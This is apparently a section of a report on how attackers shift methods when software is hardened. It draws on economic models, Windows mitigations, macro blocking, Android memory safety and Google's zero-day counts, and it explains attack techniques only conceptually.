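Böhme and Moore calculated the best strategies for a company with an asset worth $1 million that loses $25,000 in each successful attack. It faces 25 threats, whose expected costs to the attacker start at $15,000 and rise in steps of $1,000. When uncertainty is higher, the true costs scatter more widely around the expected ones.

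| | No uncertainty | Level 1 | Level 4 | Level 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One chance to invest** | | | | |
| Best number of defenses | 11 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Rounds with an attack | 0% | 2.4% | 100% | 100% |
| **Chance to add defenses later** | | | | |
| Best number of defenses at the start | 11 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Rounds with an attack | 0% | 6.1% | 15.7% | 32.7% |
| Return on security spending | 51.5% | 52.8% | 35.2% | 18.9% |

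With no uncertainty, 11 defenses are enough. This makes sense if the attacker gains what the company loses, because the first 11 attacks cost between $15,000 and $25,000 and the twelfth would cost more than it brings in. A company that has only one chance to invest adds a defense as a precaution when it is slightly unsure, but invests nothing when it is very unsure, because it doesn't know where to put the money. A company that can respond later starts with fewer defenses and waits for attacks to reveal its weak points.

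Böhme and Moore compare this with payment cards in Britain, where banks began to require a chip and PIN. Fraud in shops fell, as the banks had expected, but fraud at foreign cash machines and in remote purchases rose sharply. The banks had not foreseen how quickly criminals would change tactics, and losses on remote purchases far exceeded the forecast. Many banks then began to issue devices that check PINs for online payments. The banks could learn from the fraud because they could afford to lose some money in the meantime.

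Barth and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with weaker assumptions. Their defender starts with no knowledge of the attack graph, learns of an arrow only when an attacker uses it, and shifts budget toward the arrows that attackers have used, especially those that are easy to defend. The strategy takes account of all past attacks, so it doesn't lurch toward the latest one. They proved that over many rounds the attacker's average profit comes close to what it would be against the best fixed defense designed with complete knowledge. With T attacks, a budget B and E arrows, all of surface 1, the difference in average profit is at most

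B × √(ln E ÷ 2T) + B × (ln E + 1) ÷ T

For ten arrows, this is about 14 percent of the budget after 100 attacks and less than 4 percent after 1,000. The result also holds for several uncoordinated attackers.

A defender who learns from attacks can do better than one who plans ahead on wrong assumptions. Suppose ten targets look equally attractive but only one contains anything of value. A defender who plans ahead and can't tell them apart gives each a tenth of the budget, so the attacker's return on the valuable target is ten times what it would be if the whole budget were spent protecting it. A defender who learns from attacks finds out which target is valuable by watching where the attackers go.

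But a hundred attacks is a lot for a defender to endure. Barth and colleagues assume that no single attack is catastrophic, that the defender can move its budget without penalty, and that it sees each attack. They say that waiting is ill-suited to catastrophic attacks, because the defender may not get another round in which to apply what it learned. In the example with ten weaknesses, fixing everything for 50 is clearly the better choice if a successful attack costs 1,000 instead of 20. A lab can perhaps wait and learn from attempted fraud, but the theft of its model weights would be too damaging for that approach.

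### Chances instead of costs

Costs describe what an attacker has to spend, but they don't directly give the probability of a breach. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026), from an industry association, combines parallel and layered routes in a formula that it calls "OR-of-ANDs":

P(breach) = 1 − ∏(over paths) [1 − ∏(over layers) b]

Here b is the probability that an attacker gets past a given layer, and ∏ means that the values are multiplied together. An attacker needs only one path to work (OR) but has to defeat every layer on it (AND). If a path has three layers and each fails 10 percent of the time, the chance of getting through is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. With 100 such paths, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent.

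The paths are rarely so equal. In another of the Alliance's examples, an attacker who tries to exploit a flaw in a well-defended database has a one-in-a-billion chance of success. The attacker can instead deceive a developer with a fraudulent email, get past the security software on the developer's computer and use the passwords stored there. These steps have success rates of 1 percent, 5 percent and 90 percent, which gives 0.045 percent overall. Perfecting the database software would make no practical difference, just as raising the cost of attacking code made none when attacking people cost 30. The Alliance presents the model as conceptual and its numbers as illustrations, not estimates of real risk.

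The formula gives a different result from the weakest-link view when there are many similar paths. Closing 50 of the 100 equal paths reduces the chance of a breach from 9.5 to 4.9 percent, even though the attacker's best remaining path is as likely to succeed as before. The chance falls because the attacker in this calculation can try every path, and closing half of them leaves fewer to try.

In *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs* (2020), Abdallah, Naghizadeh and colleagues assume instead that the attacker chooses the path most likely to succeed, and that the defender detects and removes the attacker if any step fails. The chance of a breach is then the chance of success on that path, 0.1 percent, and closing half of the paths does not change it.

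Closing some of many equal routes thus helps when attackers can fail unnoticed and try again, because each closed route takes away one of their chances. If a failure exposes them, they get only one chance, and the routes they would not have chosen hardly matter. Detection makes the organization much safer overall, but it also makes the weakest-link view more accurate.

Multiplying the chances also assumes that the layers fail independently. Lohn allows for dependence with a factor f, which multiplies the probability of failure at every layer after the first. With three layers that each fail 10 percent of the time and f = 3, the chance of getting through is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.9 percent, nine times the figure for independent layers. Two layers that run the same software could fail together because one exploit might defeat both. Fixing the shared flaw would strengthen both.

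Paths can also depend on each other. The Alliance notes that a stolen password may open several paths, and that one defense, such as a second login check, can obstruct many of them.

More attackers mean more attempts, but Lohn finds that the number of layers needed grows more slowly than the number of attackers. For N independent attackers and n independent layers, each of which fails with probability p, the chance that at least one attacker gets through is

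1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

If each layer stops half of the attackers who reach it, the chance that at least one of ten attackers gets through is 48 percent with four layers and 4 percent with eight. Roughly three or four extra layers offset a tenfold increase in attackers. Attackers who use the same tools and tricks are easier to stop, because a defense that defeats one is likely to defeat the others.

Lohn also considers layers that never stop anyone for good but slow every attacker down. While the attacker finds and breaks one layer after another, the defender looks for broken layers, repairs them and expels the intruder. The defender holds out if

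number of layers > time to discover and repair ÷ time to find and break

If the defender needs 20 days and the attacker needs 4 days per layer, the defender needs at least six layers. If better code makes each layer take 10 days to break, three are enough. Hardening code can therefore help even when the attacker would eventually have found another flaw. But Lohn assumes that once a layer is broken, the defender has a continuing chance to notice the attack. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password may leave nothing visibly broken, in which case the extra days help much less.

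## Windows exploit mitigations and macro blocking, 2004 to 2025

Microsoft has spent more than twenty years adding exploit mitigations to Windows, and it has published a good deal about how attackers responded. These features leave a flaw in place but make it slower and harder to exploit. An early one, Data Execution Prevention, arrived in a 2004 update to Windows XP. Microsoft says it builds mitigations because attackers need more resources to exploit a protected flaw, and because an exploit that works only some of the time is more likely to reveal the attacker.

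### What each mitigation takes from an attacker

The classic attack on a Windows program used input that was too long. A running program keeps temporary data in an area of memory called the stack, near the address of the instruction it should return to when the current task ends. If the program copies 500 characters into a space meant for 100, the excess overwrites that address. An attacker could put instructions in the input and choose the excess so that the new address pointed to them.

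A stack cookie is a random number that a program places between its temporary data and the return address. The program checks the number before using the address and shuts down if spilled data has changed it. Attackers turned to errors in other parts of memory, above all "use-after-free" flaws, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. The attacker fills that memory with new data, which the program uses as if it were the original.

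Data Execution Prevention (DEP) marks memory that holds data and prevents the processor from running instructions there, including any an attacker has injected. Attackers responded with return-oriented programming, which strings together short fragments of code already in the program.

An attacker who reuses fragments of a program's existing code has to know where they are in memory. Address space layout randomization (ASLR), which came with Windows Vista, loads code at unpredictable positions, so addresses that work on the attacker's computer are wrong on the victim's. Attackers then looked for components whose makers had not switched randomization on, or used a second flaw to make the program reveal its layout.

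In *Trends and Challenges in the Vulnerability Mitigation Landscape* (2019), Matt Miller, then a security engineer at Microsoft, describes an overall shift from easily exploited stack errors to complex, expensive chains of several exploits. Chains are also less reliable than single exploits. If an attack needs three exploits and each works 80 percent of the time, the whole chain works about 51 percent of the time.

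Microsoft's records show the change of method. Batchelder, Lambert and colleagues (2014) found in the *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report* that stack corruption accounted for 54.2 percent of the exploited flaws they studied in 2007 but only 5.0 percent, a single flaw, in 2013. Miller told a conference that Microsoft saw none in 2014, according to a news report carried by Vulners, a security website.

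Mitigations were only part of the reason for this. Batchelder and colleagues also mention static analysis, software that searches code for errors before release and a forerunner of AI code auditing. The flaws themselves did become rarer. A chart by Miller (2020) shows that the number of stack-corruption flaws Microsoft patched fell from 25 in 2010 to 3 in 2014, while the number of use-after-free flaws rose from 44 to 184. Some of that rise must have come from researchers and attackers turning their attention to use-after-free flaws. Still, attackers never went back to stack errors in significant numbers, so this part of the hardening lasted.

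### Fewer exploited flaws, stronger attackers

Remote code execution flaws are among the most dangerous because they let an attacker run programs on someone else's computer from a distance. Microsoft's *When Vulnerabilities are Exploited* counts such flaws in Microsoft products that had known exploits and groups them by when the first exploit appeared.

| First known exploit | 2010 | 2013 | Change |
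|---|---|---|---|
| Before a patch was available (zero-day) | 17 | 13 | −24% |
| Within 30 days of the patch | 42 | 6 | −86% |
| More than 30 days after the patch | 11 | 1 | −91% |
| All exploited flaws | 70 | 20 | −71% |
| Zero-days as a share of the total | 24% | 65% | |

The figure of 17 zero-days for 2010 comes from subtracting the other two groups from the 70 flaws. Zero-days peaked at 18 in 2011 and then declined slowly, but exploits that appeared after a patch nearly vanished, so the share of zero-days rose from about a quarter to about two-thirds.

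Zero-days are mostly a tool of well-funded attackers. Batchelder and colleagues traced 16 flaws in various companies' software whose exploits came to light between January 2012 and February 2014. Attackers first used nine of them against specific targets. Only two later appeared in the kits that ordinary criminals rent, and by then patches had been widely available for months. By 2018, according to *Microsoft*, MacSurfer's news report of a talk by Miller, targeted attacks accounted for 90 percent of the zero-days exploited in Microsoft products. The rest came from people experimenting with unfinished exploits, not from criminals after money.

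So fewer flaws were exploited, and stronger attackers exploited a larger share of them. This fits RAND's scores, in which a single zero-day is nearly out of reach for an amateur but almost routine for a state agency. The rising cost of developing exploits also made undisclosed ones more valuable, which Microsoft suggests gave sellers more reason to offer one buyer exclusive use before a patch came out.

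The separation between criminals and states was not complete, however, because some criminals kept using exploits and became faster and more capable. In early 2014 the makers of criminal exploit kits needed about 30 days to add an exploit for a newly patched flaw. By the end of that year they needed fewer than ten, and by early 2015 the leading kits contained some zero-days of their own, as Miller's colleague David Weston explained at the same conference.

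Mitigations also stopped some well-funded attackers. Batchelder and colleagues list nine flaws exploited in targeted attacks in 2013 that EMET, Microsoft's free add-on of extra mitigations, would have blocked. Only about 40 percent of the Windows zero-days exploited since 2015 worked against the latest version of Windows, according to MSPoweruser's *Study*, another news item about Miller's research. Attackers could still use the rest against anyone who had not upgraded.

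The table counts flaws, and attackers may use one flaw against a single ministry or a million households. It also includes only exploits that somebody noticed. Criminals who attack everyone at once get noticed quickly, so the near disappearance of exploits after a patch is probably real. A careful intelligence agency may use an exploit for years without being discovered, so the 13 zero-days of 2013 are a minimum.

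### Whether criminals turned to deception

Miller said in a 2019 talk that criminals came to rely more on phishing (fraudulent messages), fake technical support and macros as exploits became harder to write, according to PortSwigger's *Exploit mitigation can only go so far*. He wrote in his slides the following year that many attackers had "pivoted to alternative tactics with better ROI" (return on investment). The slides contain detailed counts of flaws and exploits but no figures for this pivot.

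Microsoft had made the same claim five years earlier, when it announced that the number of computers needing disinfection because of deceptive tactics had "more than tripled" in the last quarter of 2013 and linked this to the 70 percent fall in exploited flaws (Microsoft, 2014). If that link were real, it would be a clear case of displacement.

The rate tripled mostly because Microsoft changed what its cleaning tool looked for. Batchelder and colleagues report that the tool removed malicious software from 5.6 of every 1,000 computers in the third quarter and from 17.8 in the fourth. In December Microsoft had updated it to detect Rotbrow, a supposed browser protector that secretly installed other malicious software. Rotbrow had existed since at least 2011 and had been on many of those computers for months or years. The tool was removing these old infections, and the researchers expected the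 rate to fall once it had finished.

eWeek's *Microsoft Security Report Shows Most Malware Infects by Deception* reports that Holly Stewart, a manager at Microsoft's malware center, likewise attributed the jump largely to the new detection rules and to more ransomware. She said the use of deception had still increased dramatically in the second half of 2013, which may be true, but the number in the announcement is poor evidence for it.

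Deception was also widespread before exploits declined between 2010 and 2013. Microsoft (2011) reported on a talk in which Adam Shostack, who studied how malicious software gets onto Windows computers, attributed 45 percent of compromises to social engineering and less than 1 percent to zero-days. Some criminals may have switched to deception before 2011, because DEP and address randomization were already several years old, but the practice did not begin with the decline in exploits. Similarly, remote card fraud was already thriving when chip cards arrived.

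There are at least three other explanations for what Microsoft saw, and each accounts for something.

Faster patching fits the table very well. Installing patches sooner should reduce the exploits that appear after a patch but not zero-days, which are used before a patch exists. Exploits after a patch fell from 53 to 7, while zero-days fell from 17 to 13. Mitigations should have hindered both, although a buyer of zero-days may be willing to pay for the extra work needed to get around them. Microsoft credits both faster patching and mitigations, and the figures do not separate their effects. Either way, this route became less profitable for criminals, so the uncertainty matters more for judging whether mitigations worked than for judging whether attackers moved elsewhere.

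The best-documented shift of the period was toward attacks on software from companies other than Microsoft. Criminals rented exploit kits, collections of exploits that they placed on a web page to infect visitors whose browsers or add-ons were out of date. In 2010 most of the kit attacks that Microsoft detected exploited memory errors of the kind that DEP and address randomization make harder to exploit. By 2013 Oracle's Java, which many people had installed as a browser add-on, accounted for between 84.6 and 98.5 percent of detections each month. Most kit attacks by then used flaws unrelated to memory, which the mitigations did not block.

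The victims were still Windows users, but none of these attacks count toward Microsoft's 20 exploited flaws. Hardening was probably not the only reason attackers targeted Java, because many people left old versions installed and the kits mostly used flaws for which patches had long been available. The attackers were still exploiting software flaws rather than turning to people, but in another supplier's code on the same machine.

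The explanation that deception became cheaper is the hardest to test, because criminals will switch methods if the first becomes more expensive or the second becomes cheaper, and nobody published reliable prices for both. Exploits were still profitable for some criminals. The group behind the Reveton ransomware reportedly made $50,000 a day in 2012 from infections delivered by exploit kits. Ransomware also increased the reward for getting into a computer by any means, so deception could have grown even if exploits had stayed just as easy. But that alone would not explain why so few exploits appeared after patches, unless criminals dropped a method that still worked because another paid better.

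Miller's account of what many criminals chose to do is plausible, but it is unclear how large the shift was or how much total harm changed. Miller states in the slides that customer safety has "meaningfully improved", which is convincing for attacks that need no mistake by the user. Worms such as Nimda and Sasser, which spread on their own and could infect even a careful user's computer, had once appeared regularly but had become rare.

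Microsoft's users encountered fewer exploits in the second half of 2013, but about a fifth of computers still encountered malicious software of some kind each quarter. That proportion rose at the end of the year, though new detection rules may have affected this figure too. Security software blocked most of these encounters before they became infections. Harm from exploited Windows flaws very probably fell, but the data can't show whether harm from deception rose by as much.

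### Macro blocking as a before-and-after test

Microsoft introduced exploit mitigations over many years, which makes their effects hard to isolate. The effect of macro blocking is easier to measure because Microsoft introduced it within months and analysts counted attacks before and after. Macros are small programs in Office documents that automate repeated tasks. Criminals sent documents with harmful macros and a pretext for enabling them, such as a notice that the contents would otherwise stay hidden. The macros worked as Microsoft had designed them to, so there was no flaw to fix. Microsoft instead protected people from this deception by changing Office's configuration to block macros.

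Microsoft announced in October 2021 that it would disable an old type of Excel macro by default. In February 2022 it announced that it would block VBA macros, the main type, in files from the internet. It suspended the VBA block in July after customers complained and restored it within weeks, according to The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block* (2022).

Office blocks macros based on where a file came from. When someone downloads a file, Windows attaches a hidden label, known as the Mark of the Web, recording that it came from the internet. If a document carries this label, Office does not run its macros.

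When someone downloaded a container, such as a compressed archive or a disk image, Windows labeled the container but often not the documents inside. Windows treated an unlabeled document as if it had always been on the computer, so the victim could enable its macros as before. Attackers could also put a Windows shortcut in the container instead of a document with macros. A shortcut normally opens a program or document, but it can also contain a command that starts malicious software.

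The security company Proofpoint tracks email attacks. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) compares how many campaigns used each method in October 2021 and June 2022.

| Method | Change in campaigns |
|---|---|
| Documents with macros | down about 66% |
| Containers and shortcuts together | up nearly 175% |
| Disk images (ISO files) | up more than 150% |
| Shortcut files | up 1,675% |
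| Web page (HTML) attachments | more than doubled, from a low level |

The percentage increase for shortcut files is so large because criminals had hardly used them before. A rise of 1,675 percent means 17.75 times as many campaigns, for example from 4 to 71, the smallest whole numbers that fit exactly. The combined figure for containers and shortcuts, which less than tripled, better reflects the size of the shift.

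Even the combined figure doesn't show whether the new campaigns replaced all the lost ones, because that depends on how many campaigns used each method at the start. Suppose macro campaigns fell from 100 in October 2021 to 34 in June 2022. A 175 percent increase in container and shortcut campaigns would have made up for the missing 66 only if criminals were already running about 38 of them. If they had been running 20, the increase would have added 35, and the total would have fallen by 31.

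The change of method is much better established than its effect on the total. More than half of the 15 groups that Proofpoint saw using disk images had started after January 2022, and at least ten groups had taken up shortcut files since February. These were often the same groups that had used macros, so new criminals weren't simply replacing old ones. The group behind the Emotet malware sent many macro documents in March 2022 and was using compressed shortcut files soon afterward. The Record reported that state-backed groups from Russia and North Korea also used shortcut files.

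Much of the shift happened before the block was fully in force. Microsoft only began introducing the VBA change in 2022, and Proofpoint's comparison ends before the rollout was interrupted in July. Attackers seem to have responded partly to the public announcement. The data also lack a comparison group, and a single large attack group can distort the monthly figures, as Emotet did in March.

A count of campaigns is a poor measure of harm. A campaign may consist of a hundred messages or a million, and Proofpoint counted only the campaigns its researchers had analyzed by hand. The count leaves out how many people opened the file, how many infections followed and what the criminals did next. It also misses attackers who switched from email to another method.

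Macro blocking may still have reduced harm. A disk image might have puzzled a victim who had learned to click "enable", and security software could treat disk images from strangers as suspicious. But attackers had to change little more than the packaging, and they kept the same mailing lists, the same stories and often the same malware. In terms of the weakest-link model, Microsoft closed one route but left several others that were nearly as easy, so the easiest attack became only slightly harder.

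### From OneNote to commands that victims run themselves

In late 2022, Microsoft closed part of the gap by changing Windows to pass the label on to files inside disk images. Around the same time, criminals began sending files made with OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, whose pages can contain other files. They hid a harmful file behind a large picture of a button and told the reader to double-click the button. In spring 2023, Microsoft began blocking dangerous file types in OneNote pages.

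The OneNote episode was short and resembled the previous one. Criminals found another ordinary file type that could carry a harmful program past the warnings, and they still needed a person to open it. Closing each route removed an option for good, which was a modest gain, and for a while it probably hindered criminals who were slow to adapt. But they could still trick people into opening harmful files.

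ClickFix needs no attachment, so there is no document for Office to block or file for Windows to label. A fake error message, job application or support page tells the victim to copy a line of text and paste it into the Windows Run box or a command window. The text is a command that downloads malicious software and often loads it straight into memory. Microsoft's Digital Defense Report for the year to June 2025 describes a rapid surge in ClickFix from November 2024, among both criminals and state-backed groups (Microsoft, 2025).

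The report contains two sets of figures on how attackers get in, and they give very different impressions. One comes from Defender Experts, a service in which Microsoft's analysts monitor customers' systems and notify them of attacks. In these notifications, ClickFix accounted for 47 percent of initial access, phishing for 35 percent, password guessing for 10 percent, harmful websites and search results for 7 percent, and software flaws for 1 percent.

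The other set comes from Microsoft's incident response team, which investigates breaches.

| Way in, incident response cases | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited public-facing application | 16% | 11% |
| Valid accounts | 14% | 11% |
| Social engineering | 8% | 10% |
| Phishing | 8% | 6% |
| Remote access services | 8% | 6% |
| Visits to harmful websites | 1% | 4% |
| Compromised supplier software | none reported | 2% |
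| Not identified | 19% | 20% |

Here, attackers exploited public-facing applications in 11 percent of cases, and no other identified way in was more common. Microsoft's *The state of cyber defense*, a summary of the same report, says that 28 percent of breaches began with phishing or social engineering and 18 percent with unpatched web systems. Its figures are probably higher because it leaves out cases in which investigators never found the way in.

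Defender Experts probably see many attempts on employees' computers that go no further, while incident responders see the cases that became serious. If so, software flaws matter more in serious breaches than the 1 percent suggests. The second set of figures is a good reason for organizations to keep fixing their code, which someone who read only the ClickFix chart might think unnecessary.

The incident response cases also cast doubt on whether ClickFix greatly increased successful deception. Social engineering rose by two percentage points and phishing fell by two, so their combined share stayed at 16 percent, as one would expect if the same criminals had replaced one trick with another. The figures are rounded and Microsoft doesn't state the number of cases, so small changes may mean nothing.

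Shares are an unreliable measure of displacement. Suppose an industry suffers 700 breaches through software flaws and 300 through deception. If better code cuts breaches through software flaws to 100 and nothing else changes, deception rises from 30 to 75 percent of breaches. It would look as if attackers had moved to people, although none had and there were 600 fewer breaches. Microsoft's figures on initial access are all shares, so we can't tell from them whether the total rose or fell.

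Deception has also become easier for reasons unrelated to hardened code. Microsoft reports that people clicked on 54 percent of phishing emails produced with AI automation, compared with 12 percent of ordinary ones, and that automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable. The profit figure is a projection, but a much smaller gain would draw attackers to deception even if software flaws were as easy to exploit as ever. This explanation is stronger for attackers in 2025 than for Miller's criminals a decade earlier.

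### Stronger logins and the next detour

Login security is the report's other main example of displacement. Many organizations now require a second proof of identity as well as a password, and Microsoft says this still reduces the risk of a compromised account by more than 99 percent. It says that as the strongest versions spread, attackers steal the tokens that keep users logged in or target the accounts that programs use to reach cloud services. These accounts often have wide permissions and weak protection.

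Another method is device code phishing, in which the attacker gains access without a password by persuading a victim to enter a code on a genuine login page. Of the cases Microsoft observed in the twelve months, 93 percent came in the second half. That indicates rapid adoption, though Microsoft does not say how many cases there were.

Password guessing is still by far the most common attack on identities. It made up more than 97 percent of the identity attacks Microsoft recorded in the spring of 2025, while token theft made up about 2.4 percent and direct attacks on the second login check 0.0033 percent. The evidence that attackers are moving to accounts used by programs is mixed. In one chapter Microsoft describes attackers as turning to these accounts. In another it reports that the use of one major type, service principals, to break into its cloud had stayed level or fallen slightly, perhaps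 because customers had protected them better.

The number of attempts is a poor measure of harm here, because a guessed password is usually useless where the login requires a second proof of identity. Attacks on identities rose by 32 percent in the first half of 2025, but if most of the additional attempts were guesses against well-protected accounts, successful break-ins could have fallen in that period. Token theft is much rarer than password guessing and much more dangerous, because a stolen token lets the thief skip the checks the victim has already passed.

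## Browsers, phones and memory-safe languages, 2019 to 2025

Microsoft's mitigations made memory errors harder to exploit. Around 2019, Google's Android team began to prevent such errors by writing more of its new code in memory-safe languages. Browser makers were also adding defenses in those years, and Google's analysts counted the zero-days that attackers used against all kinds of software. Their counts show fairly well what attackers did when some of the most heavily attacked programs became harder to exploit.

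### What a memory-safe language prevents

C and C++, the traditional languages for operating systems and browsers, require programmers to manage memory themselves. A mistake can make a program write input past the end of the space reserved for it, or use memory it has already released. Attackers exploited errors like these in Windows.

A memory-safe language takes most of this work away from the programmer. Java and Python check each access while the program runs and release memory only when nothing refers to it. Rust, which is fast enough to replace C++ in an operating system, does much of the checking before the program runs. Its compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, rejects code that could use memory after its release. Rust also checks lengths as the program runs and stops the program if it tries to go past the end of a space, so an attacker may be able to crash the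 program but not take it over.

A program with no memory errors can still be insecure. A shop's website has a logic flaw if a customer can order minus three items and receive a refund. A program has an authorization flaw if it checks that users have logged in but not that the file they request belongs to them. An injection flaw lets an attacker enter a command where the program expects data, and the program runs it. For example, a network device may let its administrator enter an address to test a connection, and paste that text directly into a system command. An attacker can add a second command after the address, and the device will run both.

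Rust also lets programmers mark code as "unsafe" for operations the compiler can't check, such as controlling hardware directly. Bae (2026), in *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust*, describes how a Microsoft research team used AI tools to find memory errors in Rust's core and standard libraries, which nearly every Rust program uses. Ordinary safe code could trigger some of these errors, so Rust's memory-safety guarantee depends on the unsafe code underneath being correct.

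### Android's memory errors

Memory errors fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, according to Google (2024). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20 percent for the first time in 2025. The industry norm is about 70 percent.

Memory errors can fall as a share of all flaws because other flaws increase, so the counts matter too. The Hacker News (2025) reports 223 memory errors for 2019 and fewer than 50 for 2024. Google projected 36 for 2024 from the 27 it had listed by September. Dividing each year's count by that year's share gives a rough total of all flaws.

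| Android vulnerabilities | 2019 | 2024 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | 223 | 36 |
| Memory errors as a share of the total | 76% | 24% |
| Total, calculated from the share | about 293 | about 150 |
| Other flaws, calculated from the share | about 70 | about 114 |

The total number of flaws fell by about half, although flaws other than memory errors rose by roughly 60 percent. That rise is probably no more than the system's growth would explain. In a simulation based on figures similar to Android's, Google's engineers assumed that the amount of code doubles every six years, or grows by 78 percent in five. There is little sign here that other kinds of flaws replaced the memory errors.

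Google achieved this without rewriting most of the old code, and the majority of Android's code was still in memory-unsafe languages in 2024. The engineers relied on the fact that most flaws are in new or recently changed code, because people gradually find and fix the older ones. If flaws survive for an average of λ years, the proportion left after t years is

e^(−t/λ)

Google's engineers used an average flaw lifetime of 2.5 years in the simulation. At that rate, 13.5 percent of the flaws remain after five years, so five-year-old code has 7.4 times fewer flaws than new code. An independent study of open-source software found longer lifetimes, which would give five-year-old code 3.4 times fewer flaws. The number of memory errors therefore falls quickly once programmers stop adding them, even if nobody replaces the old code.

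But the formula describes how fast people have found flaws in the past, and code does not become safer just by getting older. Flaws that were too hard to find with earlier tools remain, and an attacker with better tools may find them first. Engineers can also now replace old code with less effort. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes using AI to help rewrite giflib, a C image library, in Rust.

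Vander Stoep estimates that Android's C and C++ code has had about 1,000 memory errors per million lines. Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust had produced one, or 0.2 per million. One error is a tiny sample, and people have had less time to find flaws in the newer Rust code. But even with six errors, the Rust code's rate would have been over 800 times lower.

The single error was in an unsafe part of a program that decodes images, and Google's engineers fixed it before any public release. Attackers could not have exploited it on most Android devices because Android's memory allocator, which assigns memory to programs, surrounds large blocks with memory that programs may not access. A program that overruns such a block crashes immediately. Vander Stoep argues for keeping this kind of defense in depth even as more of the code becomes memory-safe.

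Android's figures count flaws that Google fixed, whether or not anyone had used them in an attack, so they don't show which ones attackers used. Google notes that memory errors tend to be more severe than other flaws and more likely to attract attackers, so the risk to users may have fallen by more than the total number of flaws.

### Fewer attacks on browsers, more on business software

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews the zero-days that Google's threat analysts tracked in 2025. The table also includes browser figures from *Cyber spies responsible for largest share of zero-day exploitation, says Google*, a Cybersecurity Help news item about the previous year's review. "Enterprise products" are products for organizations, such as firewalls and business software.

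| Zero-days exploited | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 78 | 90 |
| Browsers | 17 | 11 | 8 or fewer (under 10%) |
| Operating systems, including phones | 33 | 31 | 39 |
| Phones only | 17 | 9 | 15 |
| Enterprise products | about 36 (37%) | 36 (46%) | 43 (48%) |

Google's analysts revise the totals as they learn of more cases. They first reported 97 for 2023 and 75 for 2024. Both figures later rose a little, and the 2025 figure probably will too.

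Browsers were once a much larger target. Chrome, Safari and Internet Explorer accounted for 25 of the 58 zero-days in *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* (Stone, 2022). *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) credits some of the later improvement to specific defenses, including MiraclePtr, which prevents attackers from exploiting use-after-free flaws in Chrome.

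The number of zero-days used against enterprise products roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, but it did not rise every year. It rose by 64 percent in 2023, according to Stone and Sadowski, which implies about 22 in 2022. It stayed at about 36 in 2024, then rose by seven in 2025. Enterprise products' share of all zero-days still grew from 37 to 46 percent between 2023 and 2024, because attackers used fewer against everything else. That could happen without any attackers moving to enterprise products.

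The kinds of flaws changed as well. Memory errors were 39 of the 58 zero-days in Stone's review of 2021, or 67 percent, including 13 of the 14 in Chromium, the code on which Chrome is based. In 2025 they were about 35 percent. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the 2021 review used a narrower set of cases. Google's analysts later raised the count for that year to 106, and the wider set may have contained a smaller share of memory errors. The fall of almost half is still large, and it fits the change in targets. Charrier and colleagues found that injection flaws and faulty login checks were common in enterprise products, and that injection often gives an attacker reliable control and is simpler than exploiting a memory error.

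Java and Python are both memory-safe languages, but that did little to protect a SonicWall remote-access device from attack. The attackers could get past the login check because of a weakness in how the device created login tokens. They then sent the device a forged Java object, which it accepted without checking, and used a flaw in a service written in Python to gain full control.

### Ways around the browser's defenses

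Browser makers assume that some web pages are hostile, so browsers run a page's code in a sandbox, a process with very few permissions. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the part of the browser that displays pages controls only that process. To reach the rest of the device, the attacker needs at least one more flaw to escape the sandbox.

The sandbox escapes from 2025 that Charrier and colleagues examined all depended on the operating system or on graphics software for a particular kind of chip. None used a general flaw in the sandbox itself, as some earlier escapes had. A browser has to use other software on the device. When a web page contains three-dimensional graphics, for example, the browser passes the drawing instructions to a graphics driver, which usually comes from the chip's maker. Attackers found sequences of instructions that the driver handled wrongly, and could reach its flaws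 from inside the sandbox.

The attackers still needed a way into the browser first. In two of the attacks on Android, they combined a flaw in Chrome, a flaw in a graphics library and a flaw deeper in the operating system. They changed only part of the attack, as the layered model predicts when one step becomes harder and an easier substitute exists. The browser's makers could sometimes respond to flaws in another company's code, as when Google's engineers added a check to the browser's graphics code that blocked the harmful sequence of instructions.

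Other attackers avoided the long exploit chain by accepting access to only part of the phone. One group sent image files to people with Samsung phones, apparently over WhatsApp. Once a phone had saved the image, a Samsung service scanned it with a library that lacked several common mitigations. A single flaw in that library let the attackers reach all the photos and videos on the phone, though not the whole device. For a spy who mainly wants the photos, this access is nearly as useful as full control and takes much less work to get.

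Some attackers would have moved away from browsers even without better defenses. Stone (2023), in *The ups and downs of 0-days*, explains that many had come to prefer attacks that don't require the victim to click on anything, and these usually go through other programs, such as messaging apps. Stone says only that new browser defenses "could have influenced" the move. Attackers on Android sometimes didn't need a zero-day, because phone makers delivered patches so slowly that a known flaw worked just as well.

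Hardening can also hurt attackers who were not its target. Different groups increasingly find and use the same flaws, so a fix prompted by one group's attack may also break another group's exploit. This resembles a diffusion of benefits, but it happens only while the groups depend on the same flaw.

### Edge devices and stolen source code

Edge devices sit between an organization's network and the internet. They include routers, firewalls and the gateways employees use to connect from home. Just over half of the zero-days that Charrier and colleagues attributed to state espionage groups in 2025 were in edge devices and security appliances.

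An attacker on the internet can reach an edge device directly, without deceiving an employee. The device has trusted access to the rest of the network and often handles passwords, so an attacker who controls it can more easily break into other systems. The attacker can also hide there more easily, because most edge devices can't run the monitoring software that organizations install on laptops and servers, and security teams often leave them out of their inventories and central logs. For the same reason, the 14 zero-days that analysts found in edge devices in 2025 are probably an undercount.

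The news site Cybersecurity Dive reported that attackers also expected these products to be less well secured. That suggests hardening elsewhere was only part of the reason attackers chose them. A device with direct access to a network and almost no monitoring would be worth attacking even if browsers were as weak as in 2021.

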